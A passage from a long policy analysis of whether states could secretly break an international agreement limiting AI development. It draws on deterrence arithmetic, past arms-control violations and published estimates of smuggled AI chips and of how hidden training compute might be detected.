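With the starting payoffs, the next round must count for at least half as much as the present one if the victim discovers the breach after one round. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades should meet this condition easily, even without a high detection rate. The condition is stricter when discovery takes longer. If it takes four rounds, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, and the next round must count for at least 84% as much as the present one. If it takes twelve, the figure is 94%.

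Repeated play no longer deters cheating if one successful breach gives a state a decisive lead. That state no longer needs its rival's cooperation, so it collects T, the payoff for cheating on a compliant rival, in every round from the breach onward. Its total is T/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight it gives to future payoffs. This is larger than C/(1 − δ), the total from mutual compliance, for every value of δ. A state that cares more about the future then has more reason to cheat, because a permanent advantage is worth more to it.

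Inspections can still deter cheating in this harsher game. Suppose a cheater gets T for ever if it succeeds and P for ever if the other side catches it in time. Both outcomes last equally long, so the discount factor δ cancels out and the condition is again q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P), where q is the probability of timely detection. Deterrence therefore depends on timely detection and on what happens to a cheater afterwards, not on how much weight states give to future payoffs.

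### Unprofitable cheating and unlikely success

The formula gives the chance of detection at which the expected gain from cheating falls to zero. A government deciding whether to sign may instead want assurance that any cheating that does occur will probably fail. People often use "adequate verification" for both standards, but an agreement can meet one without the other.

The detection rate needed to deter cheating can differ from the rate needed to stop it. If a caught cheater's payoff is −15 and the other payoffs are as in the starting example, a 10% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a rival that cheats anyway will still succeed nine times out of ten. Without that heavy penalty, and with a prize of 100 for successful cheating, inspectors who catch 90% of violations in time leave cheating worth 10.9 on average, against 3 for compliance, so a calculating rival would try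 even though most attempts fail.

A rival might cheat even when doing so is against its interests, because it overrates its ability to hide, doubts that anyone will punish it, or values the prize more than outsiders assume. Suppose a state gets 3 if both sides comply, 2 from open rivalry and −10 if the rival breaks out. If the rival has the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, a 50% chance of timely detection is just enough to remove its incentive to cheat. But if there is still a one-in-five chance that it tries, signing is worth 1.6 to the state, less than the 2 it gets without a limit. At that risk of cheating, the state should sign only if timely detection is at least 67% likely. If the loss from a breakout is −100, the minimum rises to 96%.

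IAEA inspectors have aimed both to deter the diversion of nuclear material through the risk of early detection and to provide assurance that none has occurred. For checks that rely on accounting for nuclear material, the agency's 2001 glossary gives detection probabilities of 90% for the "high" level and 20% for the "low" one. A 20% chance of detection may worry a state with a lot to lose, but it offers little protection against one willing to gamble. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were placing more weight on assurance than on deterrence.

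The AI debate contains the same disagreement. Wagman applies the deterrence standard, while critics such as Dossier want protection against a rival that cheats even when deterrence should stop it. How much protection a state needs depends on the size of the loss it fears, but the deterrence calculation counts only the cheater's payoffs, not that loss.

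## What cheats on past arms control agreements gained

States have cheated on arms control agreements for at least a century, with gains ranging from slightly heavier warships to, in one case, a nuclear arsenal. These cases matter for the objection to AI limits because they indicate how long cheats kept their secrets, how much they achieved in that time and what the other parties did once they knew.

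### German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty

The Versailles Treaty, in force from January 1920, limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for a hawkish American think tank, describes how the German army evaded the inspectors. The Allies had let Germany appoint officers to coordinate the inspections, and these officers often blocked or delayed visits by claiming that a site was unsafe. For most of 1923 Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors because their governments had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland.

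The army also moved forbidden work to places the inspectors could not visit. The arms maker Krupp developed guns and tanks in Sweden and the Netherlands, and German crews tested German-designed submarines in Spain, Finland and Turkey. After Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, the army had four secret bases in Russia, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, argues that the army sought these ties against its government's wishes. Koch and colleagues, however, think that some senior ministers knew about the breaches and supported them.

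One of the bases was a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, which operated from 1925 to 1933. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained there, and all the German aircraft manufacturers used it to test prototypes. In Germany, the state airline Lufthansa provided cover for training. Firms built military aircraft "under the guise of civilian or sports machines", according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*, and Krupp's designers called their tanks tractors.

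Some of Germany's cheating became public long before it had much military effect. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on German arms production in the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced it in parliament. The Allies withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later anyway, with several disputes unsettled. They left any further investigation to the League of Nations, which did nothing.

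In 1922 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, which reportedly persuaded Germany to cut its army to the size the Treaty of Versailles allowed. But many people in Britain came to think the treaty too harsh, and by 1925 even France was tiring of enforcing it.

Koch and colleagues judge that Germany's breaches in the 1920s together laid the foundations for Hitler's rearmament, though no single one had a dramatic military effect. He inherited trained men and tested designs, and by 1934 the navy had 12 submarines waiting for assembly at Kiel. He expanded the forces secretly for two years, then acknowledged the air force on 26 February 1935, according to museum-digital. Britain and France protested but did nothing more. The war began four and a half years later, so lack of time does not explain why they did no more.

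### Oversized warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, but it provided for no inspections. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, report that Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than announced.

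The United States stretched the rules too. The treaty let it convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed closer to 36,000. The navy justified the extra weight with a clause that allowed more protection against air and submarine attack, though it was doubtful whether the clause applied to these ships.

Britain learned about the *Gorizia* by chance in 1936, when the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs. Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

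These breaches gave a ship more armour or firepower than its rivals expected, but anyone could still count the ships. Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced. But Japan began building it in 1937, after openly leaving the treaty system, so it is better evidence of what a state can do without a limit than of what it can gain by cheating.

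### Soviet biological weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

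In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the United States concluded that the anthrax had come from a weapons facility. By 1984 the United States was formally accusing the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological weapons programme, and in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and revealed how large it was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits soon ended, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

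The Soviet Union acquired weapons that its rivals had given up, including large quantities of anthrax, but it is hard to identify any advantage it gained over them. The United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Moscow could not use the arsenal to threaten anyone while denying that it existed.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence would have needed large radars, which took years to build. The treaty therefore required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of the country, facing outward, so that each could detect the other's preparations for a national defence early.

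In 1983 the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 km from the nearest border and pointing inland. Work had begun about four years earlier. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions a suspicion that Moscow had been testing the limits. The Soviet Union had earlier put radars up to 400 km from the border, arguably still on the edge of the country, and some people thought Washington's failure to react had encouraged it to go further.

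Moscow maintained for years that the radar was meant to track objects in space. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials told the Soviets that the United States would conclude no agreement on strategic weapons until Moscow verifiably corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to destroy the radar, which had never operated. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute. Koch and colleagues believe that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to find the radar but had assumed they could tolerate the American response.

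### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq and North Korea both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, but in the 1980s its inspectors normally visited only sites that governments had declared.

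Iraq built secret plants to enrich uranium while inspectors checked its declared sites. The programme ran for about a decade, and foreign governments did not know its full size until inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War, which the coalition fought because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Iraq had not made enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but it might have done so within a few years if Saddam Hussein had not invaded.

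The Security Council then ordered Iraq to disarm under close inspection. Koch and colleagues describe how Iraq filed false declarations and kept inspectors away from sites and documents, until a defector revealed the extent of its nuclear work in 1995. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, they found that virtually all the prohibited weapons were gone, and that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the first war. Iraq had hidden so much before the invasion that its enemies did not believe it had disarmed.

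North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Within months, the IAEA's samples showed that the country's account of its plutonium could not be right. The United States considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war would have gravely endangered Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Washington instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for energy and other economic benefits.

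The framework collapsed in 2002, after the United States learned that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003. It extracted plutonium from fuel that had been under inspection, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. By September 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests and launched two intercontinental missiles.

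This was the largest gain in any of these cases, but secrecy explains only part of it. Fourteen years passed between the suspicious samples and the first test, and North Korea made its final push for plutonium openly. The United States and North Korea's neighbours had warning, but they found no response that was strong enough to stop it and that they were willing to carry out.

### Syria's chemical weapons and Russia's cruise missile

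Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. Inspectors then found gaps in the declaration, and detected traces of agents that Syria had not listed. In 2015, three senior American officials accused the Syrian government of using chlorine against its opponents. Syria used sarin again in April 2017 and launched another major chemical attack a year later.

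The United States struck a Syrian air base after the 2017 chemical attack, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria's hidden chemical weapons helped President Bashar al-Assad terrorise rebel areas, but gave him no lasting advantage over the countries enforcing the ban, and he lost power in December 2024.

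The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors confirmed that both sides had eliminated theirs, and inspections ended in 2001. Several years later Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described in 2018 how Russia had disguised the work. It tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain missiles not meant for use on land, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

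Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. Koch and colleagues report that the Obama administration considered economic and military responses in 2015 but took no public action. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and called this a remedy for the breach. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaving instead legally freed Russia to deploy more of these missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that it would have banned. The breach gained Russia only a limited military advantage, because the treaty had always let it put missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.

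### What decided the gain

| Agreement and breach | Inspection | How long hidden | How it came out | Military gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles: German aircraft, tanks and submarines | Broad rights, often obstructed; ended 1927 | Partly until 1935 | Inspectors, newspapers, then Hitler | Trained men and designs for rapid rearmament | Early threats, later protests |
| Naval limits: oversized ships | None | Years, in many cases | Chance and later research | Slightly stronger ships | Very little |
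| Biological weapons: Soviet programme | None | Suspected from 1979, confirmed 1989–92 | Outbreak and defector | Large arsenal of doubtful use | Accusations, short-lived visits |
| ABM Treaty: Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | About 4 years | American intelligence | None | New treaties withheld until Moscow gave way |
| NPT: Iraq | Declared sites | About 10 years | Inspections after a war | No bomb | Sanctions and forced disarmament |
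| NPT: North Korea | Declared sites | Plutonium: months after inspections began; enrichment: years | Samples and intelligence | Nuclear arsenal | Aid, talks and sanctions |
| Chemical weapons: Syria | Declared sites, in wartime | Suspected early, clear by 2017 | Sampling and attacks | Weapons for use in a civil war | Air strikes, lost votes |
| INF Treaty: 9M729 | None after 2001 | About 6 years | American intelligence | Small | Treaty ended |

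The same breach matters more when the permitted forces are small. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 warheads each under its counting rules. If one of them had hidden 100 more, its force would have grown by less than 2%. Under a ceiling of 200, the same 100 warheads would have increased its force by half, and under a total ban they would have made the cheater the only nuclear power. This helps to explain why oversized cruisers made so little difference, while a few bombs greatly changed North Korea's position.

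The Soviet biological programme does not fit this rule, because the treaty allowed no weapons at all and the breach was enormous. The other side's remaining weapons limited what Moscow could do with it. A ban that left countries with no other means of defence would have been far more dangerous to obey.

Intrusive inspections made cheating slower and smaller, even when they did not stop it. Germany destroyed virtually all its tanks and heavy artillery, and did much of its later weapons work abroad, in limited quantities. Iraq's nuclear programme grew much larger at home because inspectors did not visit undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, although weaker predecessors had missed major violations. Russia tested the 9M729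 missile only after the INF inspections had ended, which is consistent with this finding.

Detection achieved little if the other parties would not act. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be which side cares more about the outcome. Hitler and Kim Jong-il cared more about their weapons than other governments cared about stopping them, whereas the Reagan administration cared at least as much about the Krasnoyarsk radar as the Soviet leaders did. Koch and colleagues also found that two-party agreements are easier to enforce, but they base this on Krasnoyarsk alone, and the United States failed to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty.

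Other writers also stress political will. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that whether disputes under the ABM, START and INF treaties were settled often depended more on politics than on technical matters, and above all on whether the parties still saw arms control as a way to protect themselves. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published Koch and colleagues' study, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. American conduct over the 9M729 missile before 2018 supports this view, but in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar Washington held up new agreements until Moscow complied.

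Iraq comes closest to the hidden breakout that critics of AI limits fear, because inspectors understood its programme only after a war fought for another reason. In most other cases, foreign governments had at least some evidence of cheating years before the cheat could have gained a decisive advantage. They had time for slow inspections and decisions because factories, aircraft and bomb material took years to produce, whereas a covert AI project might need only months.

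Several of these cases are not examples of a state being harmed because it complied. The Versailles Treaty limited Germany but left Britain and France free to arm, and the NPT let the United States keep its nuclear weapons. The naval, biological, ABM and INF agreements bound both sides, but cheating on them brought little military advantage.

South Korea is the clearest example of a country that was left worse off by complying with an arms control agreement. In the early 1990s, it signed an agreement with North Korea in which both renounced nuclear weapons. South Korea complied and now faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, though its alliance with the United States has limited the damage. Neither China nor the United States has a stronger ally that could protect it in the same way if it obeyed an AI limit and the other did not.

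### Whether states mostly comply

Sceptics see the cases above as typical. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, begins, "The history of arms control agreements is the history of violations". Koch and colleagues also say that agreements nobody ever violated are rare, but they concede that they chose their four cases because each involved a violation, which skews the sample.

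Most scholars of international law start from the impression that states usually comply with it. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Beth Simmons, who reviewed research on the subject, notes that even some leading realists would accept that compliance is fairly widespread. Realists claimed that states comply because it suits them.

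Chayes and Chayes think that counting cases cannot settle whether states generally comply with treaties. Nobody can say how much weight Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan should have against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume that states tend to comply, and they give reasons why this is plausible. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of reconsidering it every day. Governments also spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, and they regard the result as binding. If there had been no ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence, the United States would have taken some military or political step in response. Building it in breach of the treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship between the two countries.

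They also argue that states often break treaties without deciding to cheat. Some rules are unclear. The United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although a 1972 agreement banned deliberate concealment that hindered monitoring. Some states lack the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported how much they used, mostly because poorer governments could not collect the data. Some obligations also take years to carry out.

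Chayes and Chayes ask whether compliance is good enough to protect a treaty's purpose. They compare this to a motorway where the police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. American leaders likewise tolerated some alleged Soviet violations because the treaties still prevented a serious shift in the strategic balance.

Some of their examples are outdated. They describe all the alleged Soviet violations except Krasnoyarsk as open to dispute, although Yeltsin had admitted to the biological weapons programme the year before they published. They correctly report that outside pressure had persuaded North Korea to accept inspections, but the country announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, then left for good in 2003.

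Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high, but say this is weak evidence that states would keep a demanding treaty. They compare states to school orchestras that still make few mistakes after their rehearsal time is cut, perhaps because they have chosen easier music. In the same way, governments avoid treaties they expect others to break.

They measure a treaty's depth, or how demanding it is, by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The first superpower agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its 1979 successor would have allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Neither side had much reason to cheat on limits that fitted its plans.

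They use a model of two countries cutting tariffs to explain why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Without a deal, each country would charge a 100% tariff. For small cuts, doubling the size of the cut roughly doubles the benefit of the deal but quadruples the one-off gain from cheating. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% holds if the victim would punish cheating for two periods. Even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a deal to cut them by more than about 37%.

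The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty as support, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. They admit that START and the INF Treaty, which required large reductions without formal enforcement, seem to count against their argument. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made many of the cuts anyway. That may be right but is hard to test, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties.

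Both camps cite the rules on oil pollution as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied. Scholars on Chayes and Chayes's side credit the tank requirement, which was easier to check, while Downs and colleagues also credit the threat of detention. Governments made the two changes together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

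A halt to AI development would demand far more of both countries than the strategic weapons agreements of the 1970s did, since they would have to abandon work that they are investing heavily in. A high average rate of compliance across all treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a halt. It is stronger evidence that they would comply with modest limits, such as a ban on training runs that neither country had planned.

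### Gaps in the record

Nobody can settle how often states cheat on arms control by counting cases. Robert Keohane, in a survey that Chayes and Chayes cite, went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was in serious doubt. But his survey covers only one country, and it includes every kind of commitment, not just arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) classified 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their oversight. Nearly 40% had none. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The data cover the agreements' rules but not violations, so they give no rate of cheating, but they show that agreements with strong inspection, the kind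 most relevant to an AI limit, are only a small part of the record.

Undiscovered cheating is also missing from the record. The West might still only have suspected the Soviet biological programme if Pasechnik had not defected, and Iraq's enrichment plants might have stayed secret for longer if it had not invaded Kuwait. The known cases therefore understate how often states cheat, and probably how long they can hide it. They are less likely to understate the largest gains, because a state that won a decisive advantage would eventually use or announce it. North Korea, for example, tested its bombs partly to show that it had them.

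The record is also distorted because governments often refuse to sign agreements that would be easy to break. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after failing to agree on inspections for the tests that were hardest to detect. Governments that did sign agreements often had reason to think they could catch or survive a breach. A treaty on AI might be so easy to break that earlier governments would have rejected it.

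In each of these cases, cheating required building something physical, such as a radar or an enrichment plant, that others might photograph or sample. None involved software. The closest parallel to software is the knowledge that Germany preserved, because Krupp's designers were soon drawing better tanks than the ones Allied inspectors could make the army scrap.

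## Secret training and hidden computing power

Like past cheats, a state that wants to train a powerful AI model in secret must hide equipment. It needs thousands of chips, which it must buy or make, house, power and cool. Premise 2a, that a state can hide training, depends on how much of this equipment it can hide from other governments.

### The traces of a large training run

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, considers compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers need it and will probably rely on it more as AI systems take on a wider range of tasks.

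Computing power on this scale is hard to hide mainly because it uses so much electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, as much as a sizeable factory, and 500,000 need about 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Newer chips do the same work with perhaps half the electricity. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs extensive cooling equipment as well as power lines.

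A secret project also needs skilled people, who are scarce. A researcher at MIRI, the group behind the 2025 draft treaty, cites estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. The researcher guesses that progress in methods would fall to about a third of its current rate if the best 500 stopped work. Inspectors could monitor 500 named people far more easily than a whole industry. But a government could train others over several years, and AI systems may take over much of the work.

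### How other governments could find it

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's researchers suggest putting cameras and inspectors in the factories, counting the components at each stage of production, and checking that workers destroy the defective ones.

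Sales records then let inspectors compare what a company bought with what is on its premises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives an example in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

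Future chips might report their own position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, favours schemes that measure delay. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent cannot be more than 600 km away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested. The method also cannot locate a chip that never answers, although a growing number of unresponsive chips would be a warning.

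Analysts can find large sites by satellite without help from the host country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains how Epoch's analysts look for cooling units around or on top of a building, identify the type, and count the units and their fans. A model estimates power use from the count, and the analysts use that estimate to work out roughly how much compute the building holds.

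Satellite imagery works well for a building that someone has already noticed and whose owner isn't trying to disguise it. Epoch also uses building permits and other public documents that American companies have to file, but a secret Chinese project would not file them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, treats the images as one more independent layer of evidence alongside lists of data centres that vary in accuracy. Sceptics say China could put the chips inside a steelworks that already uses that much power. That would explain the electricity but not the new cooling equipment, and the steelworks would have to stop making steel or find more power.

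Customs officials and financial investigators track chip purchases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, cites six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch still counts those chips as diverted, so a supplier's inspection evidently does little to prevent smuggling.

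Insiders are the hardest source of information to plan for because no one can predict when they will come forward. In the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, defectors did so only after years of secret work. The more people a secret AI project employs, the more of them might talk.

These methods are most useful together. A missing shipment might mean only careless bookkeeping, and an unexplained building might be a warehouse. If both turn up in the same province, a government has a reason to ask for a visit.

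### Estimates of what would slip through

Smuggling into China is the best-documented way that AI chips have evaded export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

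It estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for exaggerated allegations and undiscovered smuggling to reach a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market dealers by what each might sell in a year, and got 700,000. They then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export evidence because it includes specific court cases.

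The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Epoch's median estimate is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, for example, the total would be about 190,000 if they were 80% of the trade and 1.5 million if they were 10%.

A ChinaTalk analyst reached a similar estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same period, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But both that estimate and Epoch's dealer model build on earlier work by CNAS, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

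These chips escaped American export controls, which is different from escaping a treaty. Reselling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertised them online, which is partly how reporters found them. A government project would not need to advertise, so it would be harder to notice. But inspectors under an agreement would count the chips in Chinese data centres, and nobody was doing that when these were smuggled. The smuggling figures are good evidence that sales records alone cannot account for every chip, but weaker evidence of how many a state could hide from inspectors.

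The AI Futures Project tried to estimate the second quantity for its Plan A scenario. It assumed that China began diverting chips a year before a deal and did so competently, and that the United States carried out the plan's controls competently too. It concluded that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% range) of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 0.75% of the scenario's global total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

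If American enforcement stayed as weak as it was in 2024 and 2025, when about 3% of the world's stock leaked, China could presumably acquire more. The answer also depends on requiring "unambiguous evidence", because American agencies might have strong suspicions long before they had proof.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find the rest through customer records from firms such as Nvidia. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The two figures agree, but they come from the same team.

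MIRI's researcher is more open about the uncertainty, saying that nobody knows how many chips would escape and personally guessing 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. That sounds far lower than the AI Futures figure, but the world had fewer chips when the researcher wrote, and the two ranges are much closer as shares of the world's stock.

| What the estimate counts | Range in H100-equivalents | Middle | Rough share of world stock |
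|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | 660,000 | 1.3–7% of the 2025 stock |
| Chips China could divert in the year before a deal | 200,000–2.8 million | 1.5 million | 0.1–1.4% of the 2029 stock |
| Chips that would escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty | 10,000–500,000 | none given | 0.05–2.3% of the 2025 stock |

The shares for 2025 use a world stock of about 22 million, based on Epoch's statement that 660,000 was roughly 3%. The range for the year before a deal assumes the scenario's figure of 200 million.

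China has reason to worry about hidden American chips too. At the end of 2025 it had about 2 million H100-equivalents out of the world's 22 million. If every country hid 1%, China would be hiding 20,000 and the rest of the world, led by the United States, 200,000.

### What the hidden chips could train

Chips become training capacity only when someone runs them together for weeks. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Dividing one by the other gives

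3 × 10^29 ÷ 27 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per chip in 100 days

or about 1.1 × 10^20 a day. The 660,000 smuggled chips could therefore do

660,000 × 1.1 × 10^22 ≈ 7 × 10^27 FLOP

in 100 days. Companies no longer publish the compute they use for training, but outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On that basis the smuggled chips could have completed about fifteen such runs in 100 days. Frontier runs have probably grown since, so the table also shows a run ten times larger. The power figures assume H100s.

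| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Days to repeat a 2025 frontier run | Days for a run ten times larger | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 450 | 4,500 | 14 MW |
| 500,000 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 9 | 90 | 700 MW |
| 660,000 | 7.3 × 10^27 | 7 | 68 | 920 MW |
| 1.5 million | 1.7 × 10^28 | 3 | 30 | 2,100 MW |

These times are optimistic for the cheater because they assume that all the chips sit in one place and lose little time waiting for data, but the smuggled chips went to many different buyers. At a third of the assumed speed, 500,000 chips would take nine months to finish the larger run. A hidden project would also need computing power for experiments before it knew what to train.

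Even so, the upper estimates would allow a state to train a model of roughly frontier size in secret. Epoch compares the 660,000 smuggled chips to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. Keeping up with the declared projects would be much harder. In the AI Futures scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents are openly used for AI research by 2029. A secret project with 1.5 million would have 1/67 as many, and the scenario's own Chinese project, with about 500,000, would have 1/200 as many. Kokotajlo argues on these grounds that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

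That argument applies to an agreement that lets declared development continue, as Plan A does. MIRI's treaty would stop the declared projects. A cheater would need to surpass only models that others had agreed not to improve, so the same hidden chips could be more useful. Ten thousand of them would pass the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, while the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored would need about a year and a half.

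### Spreading training over many sites

A state could avoid building one conspicuous data centre by dividing the training among many small ones. But chips training one model have to share their results constantly, and links between distant buildings are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Engineers can let each site work longer on its own before sharing, or compress what it sends, but both methods usually waste some computing power.

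Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used specialised AI chips. The post also reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, an operation too large to keep secret. But the volunteers and companies behind decentralised runs have had little need to scatter their chips, so a government with a strong reason to do so might get further.

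Splitting 100,000 H100s among 100 sites would cut the power needed per site from 140 megawatts to 1.4, about what a large office building uses. Satellites would be unlikely to pick out such a site. But the project would still need all 100,000 chips, and it would have to staff more buildings and move more data between them.

Dispersal also gives investigators more chances. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, at least one comes to light with a probability of

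1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

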